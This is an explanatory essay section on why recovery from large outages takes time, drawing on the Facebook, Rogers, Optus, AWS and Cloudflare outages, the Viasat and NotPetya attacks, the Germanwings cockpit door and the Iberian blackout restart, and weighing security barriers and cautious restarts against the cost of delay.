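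The policy did roughly what it was meant to do. Large faults, each affecting more than 100 people, caused 92 to 94% of the affected customers to lose power but accounted for only 8 to 14% of the total downtime, measured by adding up the hours that each fault lasted. Most of the downtime, 85 to 88%, came from small faults that waited a long time for repair and affected fewer than 10% of the customers.

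After moderate events, which caused between 101 and 519 faults each, crews restored everyone's power within 24 hours. After the six extreme events, which caused between 1,373 and 3,315 faults each, some customers cut off by small faults waited as long as 170 hours. By the study's measure, the share of large faults that crews could deal with promptly fell from about half in moderate events to about a fifth in extreme ones. The backlog of small faults peaked about a day after the backlog of large faults that had not received priority, and it was three times as big.

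This looks like a queue for a limited number of crews, but Afsharinejad and colleagues have no data on how many crews were at work. Bad weather and blocked roads may explain some of the longer waits. Policy doesn't entirely determine the order of repair, since fixing the transformer outside a house won't restore power until the substation that feeds it is working.

Repairing the largest faults first makes sense when every customer loses about the same from an hour without power, but it works badly for someone on a home ventilator at the end of a rural line. A fault there counts as small, and the harm time is however long the ventilator's battery lasts.

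### Two attacks that left the repair to be done by hand

Attackers have deliberately produced the same pattern as the accidental CrowdStrike outage. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected homes and businesses in Europe to a satellite run by the American company Viasat. Western governments later attributed the attack to Russia. Viasat reported in March that the attackers had got into the part of the network it used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands that overwrote important data in the memory of a large number of modems at once.

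Viasat could normally maintain the modems over the same connection, but a modem with overwritten memory could no longer join the network. The hardware was undamaged, and a factory reset could restore the modem. Even so, by the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors, and each customer still had to receive one and plug it in.

In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, so the slow replacement of their modems did much less harm than if they had stopped. But Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them from a distance, which would matter more the longer it lasted, as faults built up that somebody would have to drive out to fix.

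The Danish shipping company Maersk had more to rebuild. In June 2017, attackers hid a destructive program, now called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company, it copied itself from computer to computer and scrambled their disks beyond recovery. Deleting one file could not repair this damage, so Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that this took ten days, and he thought it would normally have taken six months.

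That is nearly 5,000 machines a day, which supports one objection to the crew model, that the number of crews isn't fixed. Maersk brought in outside consultants and had hundreds of people working on the recovery. Snabe also said that the company's business fell by only 20% during those ten days, because staff did the rest by hand. The attack still cost Maersk an estimated 250 to 300 million dollars.

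Part of Maersk's rebuilding depended on a single surviving server. The company kept the records of who could use its network on about 150 servers, which copied one another so that the loss of any one wouldn't matter. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had knocked offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to the recovery team in England, so employees carried it there by plane, handing it over at an airport in Nigeria.

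The power cut was a friction that helped Maersk far more than it hurt. It kept NotPetya out of the server that Maersk most needed, while the flight added perhaps a day or two to the recovery. But it was luck that Maersk could hardly have planned on.

### The same kind of mistake with a remote repair

On 18 November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare made a mistake much like CrowdStrike's. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks and unwanted automated visitors. Its machines recognise those visitors using a file that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. That morning, a change to a database filled the file with duplicate entries and roughly doubled its size. The software that read the file could handle at most 200 entries, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Visitors to many of the websites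 Cloudflare serves saw error pages.

In both cases a company automatically sent a file to all its machines, and the file violated an assumption in the program that read it. The Cloudflare times below come from the account its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published the same day.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first failures to stopping the faulty file | 78 minutes at most | About three hours |
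| From then until most of the service was back | Hours to days, depending on the customer | About six minutes |
| Full or nearly full recovery | Nearly eleven days | Less than six hours |
| How the repair reached the machines | Often by hand | Over the network |

Cloudflare was much slower to stop the damage. For a while its database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. Once they knew the cause, they sent out an older copy of the file and restarted the software everywhere. Only one program had crashed on Cloudflare's machines. The operating system was still running, and the engineers could still reach it.

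On-site repair explains only part of the difference between six hours and eleven days. Cloudflare owns its machines and has specialists watching them at all hours, while CrowdStrike's customers were tens of thousands of separate organisations, some with very few technicians. There were also far more computers to fix in 2024. Even if every repair could have been done remotely, recovery would have been uneven if it still needed each organisation to do something.

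The CrowdStrike outage offers a fairer comparison. Two identical laptops in the same office might both be crashing repeatedly. Both need the same correction for the same fault. One has a network cable, connects in time during a restart and downloads the corrected file. The other is on Wi-Fi, keeps failing to connect in time and has to wait for a technician. The technician's repair takes only ten minutes, but if the second laptop is one of 2,000 that seven people are working through over a weekend, it waits 24 hours on average.

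## Lost tools and security barriers that keep repairers out

In July 2024, technicians repairing crashed laptops sometimes needed a recovery key that was stored on a server that had also crashed. The repair depended on a tool that ran on the failed system, and a security barrier meant to stop thieves was also keeping out the owner. Facebook had both problems on a much larger scale on 4 October 2021, when one command disconnected all its data centres.

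### How Facebook's engineers lost their way in

Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure at Facebook, explained the failure the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. The company's data centres exchange traffic over its backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, and engineers often take part of it offline for maintenance. During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity took down all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

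A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run name servers, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. The sites also advertise routes to these servers so that the rest of the internet can find them. A site that can't reach the data centres withdraws its routes, which makes sense when one site has a bad connection and others can take over. With the whole backbone down, all the sites withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

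Facebook's engineers normally reach the data centres over the network that had just failed. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate also depended on the name servers. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate way to reach and control equipment when the main network is down, failed as well. Janardhan doesn't explain why, although the reason is probably the most useful thing another company could learn from the outage.

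Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but the buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the procedures that let the engineers in and allowed them to work on the machines took extra time, and they couldn't confirm the cause or restore the backbone until that was done.

Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* puts the start of the outage at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and its end that evening, roughly six hours later. Janardhan gives no times for the separate steps, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the locked buildings and how much from travel, diagnosis and the slow restart that Facebook used to avoid a surge of traffic.

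The hardened buildings did not slow this failure, because the command arrived over the network. In the earlier condition, h was zero and r was positive. Johnny Young, a security expert quoted by Communications of the ACM, thought that a hacker who got into the network could have done the same damage with a single command. The main barrier Janardhan describes on that route is the audit tool, which failed.

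### Two phone companies cut off from their own networks

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, deleted a filter from some of its routers during an upgrade. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed on. Without it, they flooded the core routers, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. The core routers began to fail within two minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

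Rogers' engineers usually repaired routers over a management network, but that network ran through the core network that had failed. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that remote staff couldn't get into the management network and that the company's operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Staff took 2 hours 7 minutes to reach the centre, and Rogers had to send others to the affected routers. Most staff used Rogers phones, so they also had trouble calling one another. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending rival networks' SIM cards to its remote sites.

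The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they couldn't at first read the error logs on the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and it was hard to know which one to undo. The engineers focused at first on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the routers that were flooding them. Xona Partners blames both the missing information and the overlapping changes, but doesn't estimate how much of the delay each caused. Better access would have shortened the search, but perhaps not by most of the 14 hours.

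Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, had a similar flood of routing information at 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023. Rogers' core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and Xona Partners thinks one could have prevented the Canadian outage. Optus's routers did have a limit, and when the flood exceeded it, about 90 of them disconnected themselves from the core, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. This failsafe protected the routers but left 10.2 million subscribers without a working network. The chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told senators that her team hadn't known about the failsafe.

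At 10:30 a.m., almost six and a half hours after the failure, Optus began a hard reboot. Its teams had to restart about 100 devices at 14 locations by hand, and they looked for the root cause only after the network was largely back, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. Kyabram Free Press' *Pretty lousy Optus chief grilled over lengthy outage* reported that recovery took longer than Optus expected because some routers had to be restarted on site. Optus could repair its network before it understood the failure, but at Rogers, restarted core routers would probably have crashed again for as long as the flood continued.

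| | Facebook, 2021 | Rogers, 2022 | Optus, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff lost | Normal and out-of-band access, many internal tools | Management network, router logs, company phones | Some contact with one another, remote control of some routers |
| Time to find the cause | Not published | About 14 hours | Found after service returned |
| Work on site | Data-centre equipment | Affected routers at remote sites | About 100 devices at 14 locations |
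| Time until most service was back | About six hours | Nearly 24 hours | About 12 hours |

In both phone outages, more than half the time had passed before the engineers began the repair that worked.

Companies can easily overlook this delay because it appears only when nearly everything fails. If one region goes down, engineers can still work through the rest of the network, so their tools seem reliable. Optus had rehearsed the loss of routers across entire states but never a national shutdown, according to Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan to address total outage* (2023). Facebook's drills had taken whole regions offline, but not the global backbone. Response times from these drills are a poor guide to a total failure, when engineers lose all remote access and someone has to travel to the equipment.

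Even a fast repair would have come too late for some customers, since a person calling an ambulance may come to harm within minutes. In both countries, many phones couldn't reach the emergency services through another company's network because they stayed connected to their own network's masts, some of which were still transmitting. Optus first reported 229 failed emergency calls but later raised this to at least 2,697. Rogers took nearly four hours to warn the networks that handle emergency calls, and explained that its operations centre had been cut off. It never told customers about workarounds such as removing the SIM card, which could let a phone use another network. The loss of communications therefore delayed both the repair and the warnings that would have helped people manage until service returned.

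Rogers has since built a separate management network. It has also confirmed that it carried out all the recommended measures, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024). The Australian government has agreed to require operators to keep remote access to their management tools when the core fails.

### Recovery keys on crashed servers

Engineers who reach a machine may still be unable to repair it. Many companies encrypt their computers' disks so that someone who steals a laptop can't read its files. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, requires a recovery key when somebody starts the computer in an unusual way, since a thief might do the same. The manual repair for the CrowdStrike crash needed this kind of start.

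Each computer has its own recovery key, so technicians couldn't use one key for all of them. Stanford University IT's *When and how would I need to retrieve my computer's encryption recovery* reports more than 700 requests for help after the outage and a need for recovery keys "in great numbers". Eric Grenier, a Gartner analyst, told Ruth (2024), in *CrowdStrike Aftermath*, that some repairs also required special administrator rights, and that organisations may not have been prepared for these requirements.

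Many organisations keep their BitLocker recovery keys in Active Directory (AD), the Microsoft system that also controls who can log in. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024) explains how to look them up there. But AD runs on Windows servers, and some of those had crashed. The Register quoted an administrator whose team kept its keys in a service it couldn't log in to "because our AD is down". In *Windows update causes airlines, bank outage*, a FreeBSD forum user repeated the remark and blamed the administrators, comparing them to someone with no spare key to their house.

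If the key needed to repair a server is stored only on that server, nobody can get the key when the server fails. One copy stored elsewhere is enough to prevent this. CrowdStrike recommends keeping backups in several secure places, but the same faulty file can crash two Windows servers that both run Falcon, so they don't really count as separate places. A printed list of keys in a safe would survive, but anyone who stole it could unlock every laptop on the list.

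Some technicians didn't need the keys. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes a method that spread on social media on the day of the outage, which skips the request for the key and switches Windows to safe mode. CrowdStrike published similar instructions the next day, labelled experimental. Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested the method, explained that it didn't break the encryption. A security chip in the computer still protected the disk, and the user still had to log in and also enter a PIN if the owner had set one.

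The owners of these machines could have avoided most of the delay without giving up any protection if they had known the method, but it took time to reach them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* (2024) first directed people to CrowdStrike's BitLocker advice on 22 July, three days after the crash. Gujer was about to teach a course on defeating BitLocker's default settings, including a way to intercept signals between the chip and the processor. A well-equipped thief might therefore have got into some laptops more easily than a technician without the key.

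### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

Before September 2001, a determined person could break into an airliner's cockpit. After that month's hijackings, regulators required doors that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and attempts to force them open. On 24 March 2015, one of these doors kept a captain out of the cockpit while his co-pilot flew a Germanwings Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

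The cockpit door's designers had planned for a pilot who collapses. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official French report, explains that the crew can enter an emergency code outside the door to sound a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If no one inside responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot can refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this as often as necessary. This presumably guards against a hijacker who has forced someone to reveal the code, but it also leaves the final decision about entry to whoever is in the cockpit.

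| Time (UTC) | Event | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain leaves the cockpit | 10 min 42 s |
| 9:30:53 | The co-pilot sets the autopilot to descend to 100 feet | 10 min 13 s |
| 9:34:31 | Someone outside requests entry | 6 min 35 s |
| 9:35:32 | Someone begins knocking on the door | 5 min 34 s |
| 9:39:30 | Violent blows on the door begin | 1 min 36 s |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountainside | 0 |

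The first request for entry may have been routine, so the knocking more reliably shows when the captain knew that something was wrong. If the emergency code had worked then, he could have been inside with about five minutes left. Like the bars on the house in Georgia, the barrier delayed the rescuer but not the harm, although here the person causing the harm also controlled the lock.

Getting into the cockpit might not have been enough to prevent the crash. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit while a relief co-pilot was putting the aircraft into a dive. The captain pulled back on the controls and asked for help, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and all 217 people on board died. BEA lists other crashes that a second pilot couldn't prevent despite being present throughout.

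The same list contains a case in which the barrier probably helped. In 2012, a JetBlue captain began talking incoherently during a flight and left the cockpit. He tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him while the first officer and an off-duty captain landed the plane in Texas. A locked door blocks whichever pilot is outside, and its designers can't know in advance whether that pilot will be the dangerous one.

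After the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door, and their presence might also make suicide less likely. BEA saw possible benefits but warned that letting another person into the cockpit could bring new security risks. It recommended no change to the doors because it considered attacks from the cabin a greater threat than another crash like this one.

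### Are the barriers worth a slower recovery?

Janardhan defended Facebook's hardened systems in a similar way. "I believe a tradeoff like this is worth it", he wrote, because the company got much better security every day in exchange for a slower recovery from an event he hoped would be rare.

We can test this by comparing two yearly averages. The cost of slower recovery is the number of such outages per year, times the extra hours the barrier adds to each, times the loss per hour. The benefit is the loss from break-ins that the barrier prevents. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that the 2021 outage cost Facebook about $60 million, or about $10 million an hour over six hours. The outage frequency and extra hours in the next table are guesses.

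| Extra delay from the barrier | One such outage every 20 years | One such outage every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.5 million a year | $2 million a year |
| 3 hours | $1.5 million a year | $6 million a year |
| 5 hours | $2.5 million a year | $10 million a year |

If a serious break-in would cost Facebook $1 billion, the barrier must lower the yearly chance of such a break-in by one percentage point to pay for itself in the table's most expensive case, and by a twentieth of a percentage point in the cheapest. These are small reductions, so Janardhan's judgement looks reasonable from the company's point of view, even if the delay lasted several hours.

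But nobody outside Facebook, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how many break-ins the hardening prevents or what they would cost. The $60 million also covers only the company's own losses. A mattress company told Communications of the ACM that it couldn't reach its customers for a full day of a week-long sale, and in many countries people rely on Facebook's WhatsApp for ordinary messages. If users lost ten times as much as Facebook did, the costs in the table would be eleven times as high.

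Optus had no comparable security barrier, but its outage shows how little of the cost of a slow recovery may fall on the company. The outage affected an estimated 400,000 small businesses. Nine days later, Optus was discussing claims worth 430,000 Australian dollars and had paid out 36,000. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to accept slower repairs than its customers would choose.

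We can do a rough version of the same calculation for the cockpit door, using deaths. BEA's list has one other crash after 2001 in which a pilot was apparently locked out, which killed 33 people in Namibia in 2013. Together with Germanwings, that makes 183 deaths in the 13 years after governments agreed to reinforce the doors, or about 14 a year. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. On these figures, the doors prevent more deaths than they cause if they stop an attack on that scale more often than about once in 210 years.

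This calculation probably overstates the deaths due to the doors, since it assumes that opening them would have saved everyone on both flights. The doors' benefit is harder to estimate, because airports also improved their screening after 2001 and passengers became more willing to fight back. The doors may be only part of the reason that attacks didn't happen. BEA warns that airlines and crews under-report incidents involving pilots' mental health.

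Even if a barrier is better than none, a different design might be better still. BEA considered letting pilots open the door with a fingerprint, giving a key to the pilot who leaves the cockpit, and moving the door back so that the toilet is on the cockpit side. It objected that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. The objection to moving the door seems to be mainly about cost, because hijackers would still face the same reinforced door, but passengers would lose a toilet. Likewise, Janardhan makes a good case for keeping strangers out of Facebook's data centres, but that case doesn't justify all the time the company's own engineers spent getting in.

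## Why restarting a failed system takes longer than the failure

Engineers may correct a fault but still be hours from restoring normal service. On 20 October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, restored a missing address record at 2:25 a.m., but customers couldn't launch new servers normally until 1:50 p.m. Part of the delay came from an overload that sustained itself after its original cause was gone. Engineers also deliberately brought the load back slowly to avoid a second failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes none of those eleven hours to travel, locked rooms or missing keys. Removing physical barriers like these speeds up a repair, whereas restoring the load faster could have prolonged the recovery.

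### How an overload keeps itself going

Computer scientists call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. The term comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021), which draws on years of experience with large computer systems and distinguishes three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload without help. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher and everything still works, but a temporary overload can be the trigger that pushes the system into the third state. There, feedback called the sustaining effect keeps the system permanently overloaded, and it does almost no useful work.

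Retries are the most common sustaining effect. When a service takes too long to respond, the programs that use it send their requests again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same machines then cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, responses come too late, and the programs retry, so the load doubles to 1,400. When the other work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service still receives 1,400 requests a second, so responses stay late and the retries continue.

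The service handled 700 requests a second before the trigger, but it can't recover at that rate. As long as senders make every request twice, the load stays above the service's capacity of 1,000 unless original requests fall below 500 a second. More retries lower this limit. If senders make each request up to n times, a service with capacity C can be sure of recovering only when the original load is below C/n. For this service, the limit is 250 with three retries per request and about 167 with five.

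A cache, which stores answers so that a database doesn't have to look them up again, can create an even bigger gap. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle. Operators may then have to turn away nine requests in ten until the cache has refilled.

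Companies accept this risk because the vulnerable state is cheaper. To handle 700 requests a second in the stable state, the first service would need capacity for 1,400, or 40% more than it has, and the extra machines might not be needed for years. Engineers may also overlook the risk if they watch only the daily error rate. Brooker points out in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that retries lower that rate, so engineers may keep adding them until a small outage becomes a long one.

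### How long these failures last

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fitted the pattern. Retries sustained more than half of them. Of the 18 with a known duration, seven lasted between four and ten hours, more than in any comparable range. The longest lasted just over three days. Engineers had to reduce the load directly in more than half of the 21 cases, for example by dropping requests. Some also restarted servers to clear the queues.

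These durations probably overstate the length of a typical metastable failure, because companies seldom publish a report on one that ended within minutes. Many reports also left out details, so Huang and colleagues sometimes had to guess whether there was a sustaining effect. Metastable failures are still common among large failures, making up at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the survey.

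Huang and colleagues describe a failure at Twitter, where two of them worked. Engineers raised the load on an important service as a test on a busy day. The share of successful requests began to fall, so the operators cut the load 35 minutes after the peak and again 23 minutes later. By then the load was more than 20% below its level before the test, but the success rate was still falling and the queue was more than 50% longer. The waiting requests took up memory, so the machines spent more time clearing memory and less time on requests, which kept the queue long. The service recovered only after the operators restarted it.

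A restart works because it clears the queue, but the queued requests are lost. It can also empty caches that the service needs to handle its normal load. An operator who doesn't know what is sustaining the failure can't easily tell whether a restart will end it or make it worse.

### Predicting the loop and breaking it

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for finding these loops before a failure exposes them. The tools range from a mathematical model that runs in seconds to a test service on real cloud machines that takes hours. The paper's example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Each sender waits five seconds for a response before retrying, up to five times. In a simulation, the load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5.

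Whether the server recovers after the surge depends on how many requests it allows in its queue. With a limit of 150 it stays stuck, but with a limit of 35 it recovers. A request at the back of the longer queue waits about 15 seconds, by which time its sender has given up and tried again. These retries can turn the 5 original requests a second into 30, three times what the server can handle, so the queue stays full. A request at the back of the shorter queue waits only about 3.5 seconds and gets its response in time. The server with the shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but it doesn't spend time on requests whose senders have given up.

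The fast tools are approximate. After the surge, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests on the real machines than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues accept that operators most trust a test of the actual service, which is also the slowest and most expensive step. The team, several of whom work at AWS, presented the tools five months before the October outage, in which one of the company's systems collapsed in much this way.

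In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how the parts of a system interact. Each part responds to trouble in a way that would help if it were alone but makes things harder for another part. For example, a sender that gets no reply repeats its request, and processing the duplicate takes up time the server needed for someone else's request. In their model, the failure disappears if senders wait longer and longer between retries.

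This wait is a friction that speeds up recovery. It makes r negative in the earlier condition, because slower retries leave the server more time for useful work. But the wait may be unnecessary. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which can also prevent the failure.

They also redesigned a system that manages servers for a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers had kept rising and falling during the failure. They proved that the new design recovers from the kinds of shock they specified, but the proof doesn't cover other kinds, and they call the method a modest first step. They report that engineers still depend on drastic measures, such as a restart or cutting off communication, to end a metastable failure already under way.

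### The AWS outage by the clock

The October outage began in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia, with the address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of an automatic program kept the record up to date. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but then fell so far behind that it replaced a newer list with its old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the record empty. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

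| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Length | What delayed the launch of new servers |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Engineers had to find the empty record and restore it |
| 2:25 to 4:14 a.m. | 1 h 49 min | The software that manages physical servers was stuck |
| 4:14 to 5:28 a.m. | 1 h 14 min | Engineers limited its work and restarted parts of it |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min | Network settings for new servers had piled up |
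| 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 3 h 14 min | Engineers still had to lift the limits on requests |

The engineers had traced the problem to the address record by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 a.m., temporary fixes had brought back internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair, so losing tools contributed to the delay here too. Restoring the record removed the trigger, but less than a fifth of the outage had passed by then.

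The next delay came from leases. AWS's management software holds a lease, which is a temporary record, on each physical server and renews it by checking on the server every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed from 11:48 p.m. on, and the leases gradually ran out. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

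When DynamoDB returned, the management software began to set up all the missing leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before the software could complete them, and each retry added to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse": the software was busy but made no progress. In the earlier terms, the empty record was the trigger and the repeated attempts were the sustaining effect.

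AWS hasn't published the number of servers or the time limit, but made-up figures show how this can happen. Suppose 20,000 servers need leases, the software can set up 1,000 a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. The first 5,000 attempts succeed. The other 15,000 expire, and 15,000 new attempts join the back of the queue. If expired attempts take as long to process as live ones, the software needs 15 minutes to get through them, and by then the new attempts have expired too. If engineers clear the queue and let in 4,000 attempts at a time, each batch finishes in four minutes, before its attempts expire, and all the servers have leases within 20 minutes.

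The engineers did something similar at 4:14 a.m., when they restricted incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty the queues. This restored the leases in 74 minutes. They had spent the previous 109 minutes carefully trying other measures because no procedure existed for this failure. A tested procedure would probably have saved much of that time, although they would still have had to recognise the problem. AWS has since said it will add tests of this recovery process.

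A tested procedure would have helped less over the next five hours. The software that sends network settings to new servers had a backlog to clear, so customers could launch a server but not always connect to it. AWS's automatic health checks then marked some working equipment as broken because the settings hadn't arrived, and took it out of service. This left some applications short of capacity until engineers turned off part of the mechanism at 9:36 a.m. AWS later decided to limit how much capacity the mechanism can remove.

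Some customers waited much longer than the times in the table. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. During the outage it couldn't launch the replacements, so the affected databases stayed unavailable. AWS staff restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 26 hours after the address record was correct again.

### How Spain and Portugal restarted their grids

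A blackout on 28 April 2025 cut off all electricity in mainland Spain and Portugal and affected nearly 60 million people, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Like an overloaded server, a blacked-out grid stays down after the trigger has gone, but it does so because most power stations need outside electricity to start, and after a total blackout there is none.

The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the factual report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first large loss at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high. Smaller generators had begun to drop out about a minute earlier. Further losses followed at 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, and by 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed. The final report,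 summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including generators in Spain that disconnected one after another and gaps in voltage control.

No operator could have travelled anywhere or obtained a signature in the time available. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but these defences couldn't stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. The chance to stop the failure was therefore gone almost from the start, and after that the important thing was how soon each customer's supply came back.

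Restarting a grid without outside electricity is called a black start. It begins at the few power stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric ones. Operators use each of these stations to supply the surrounding area, which forms an electrical island. They then extend each island to other power stations so that these can start too, and eventually join the islands together.

Operators have to match supply and demand at every step because a grid stores very little energy. INESC TEC's *Retrospective and Lessons from a blackout* (2025) explains that the European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, which falls when people use more power than the generators produce and rises when they use less. If the frequency moves too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves. Reconnecting a town makes little difference to a large grid, but in a small, newly restarted section it may take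 more power than the station can add in time, so the station disconnects and the section loses power again.

INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, reports that operators in Portugal first reconnected about 5 megawatts (MW) at a time, then 10 and then 30. Adding 30 MW to an island supplying 60 MW increases its load by half, but restores only about 0.5% of the 5,900 MW that Portugal had lost. The steps can therefore grow as the grid does. If each step took five minutes, which is a guess, restoring the whole country would take about four days in steps of 5 MW and more than 16 hours in steps of 30 MW. Portugal took less than 12 hours, partly because it could work from more than one place at once and later received power from Spain.

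| Time on 28–29 April | Portugal | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 12:35 to 12:44 | The operator requests two black starts | A power line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | | The link with Morocco is live again |
| 15:30 | | Eight islands are running |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two islands are running | |
| 18:36 | The first line from Spain is live again | |
| 00:22 | The transmission grid is complete | |
| 04:00 | | The transmission grid is complete |

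Spain had outside power within 11 minutes, while Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for its first island, a section of the grid running on its own. Portugal still finished first, but it had less than a quarter of Spain's demand to restore. PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout* gives most of these times, and Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports the eight Spanish islands.

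Some attempts to restart the grid failed. Power Peak Digest mentions failed black starts and lines that disconnected repeatedly, and the news agency Lusa (2025) adds that operators had to rebuild some of the islands. INESC TEC warns that reconnecting customers too quickly can cause new collapses, "which indeed did occur". These failures are evidence that the slow steps had a purpose, since operators lost islands even while taking those steps.

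Some customers were still without power after the transmission grid was restored. At about 10 p.m., Spain had voltage at 62% of its substations but had restored only 43% of demand. All the substations were live by 4 a.m., but Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that 99.95% of demand was not restored until 7 a.m., about 18 and a half hours after the collapse. Operators can shorten the wait for the people at greatest risk by reconnecting them first. REN, the Portuguese operator, said in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) that it was preparing to supply hospitals, the security forces, airports and transport before other customers.

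### Which delays would it help to remove?

Delays in a recovery can have very different causes. The AWS engineers spent 109 minutes looking for a way to restart the lease system, and a written procedure could have saved some of that time at no risk to the recovery. The backlog of network settings took time to clear partly because the software could process only so many an hour. Finally, the engineers were cautious about lifting the limits on requests. They began at 11:23 a.m., 47 minutes after launches were working normally, and took nearly two and a half hours to finish. Facebook was similarly cautious in 2021, when it brought its services back gradually.

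Outsiders can't tell whether AWS could have lifted the limits in one hour instead of two and a half, because a successful careful restart looks the same whether or not the care was necessary. Engineers who have just had a serious outage also have good reason to be more cautious than the odds alone would justify. So we shouldn't assume that all deliberate slowness is useful.

Whether a faster restart saves time depends on how likely it is to cause another collapse. Suppose operators can restart a grid in four hours, with a 50% chance that it collapses at the end and they have to begin again, or in ten hours with no risk of collapse. The quick method takes eight hours on average, so it is still faster. It becomes slower on average only if the chance of collapse is above 60%, or if a collapse also damages equipment.

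But some people in a blackout can go without power longer than others before they are harmed. A hospital with 12 hours of fuel is safe with the careful method, but with the quick one it runs out one time in eight, after three collapses in a row. Someone at home with a ventilator battery that lasts five hours has an even chance with the quick method and no chance with the careful one. The extra six hours of care protect the hospital but harm the person on the ventilator, unless somebody brings another battery.

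Practice can improve both results. If it reduced the chance of collapse from 50% to 10%, the quick method would take less than four and a half hours on average, and the hospital would run out of fuel only one time in a thousand. The final report on the Iberian blackout recommends this kind of preparation and, according to Digital Substation, calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years and after any significant change to the systems that control voltage or protect the equipment.

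## Permissions, working hours and patching

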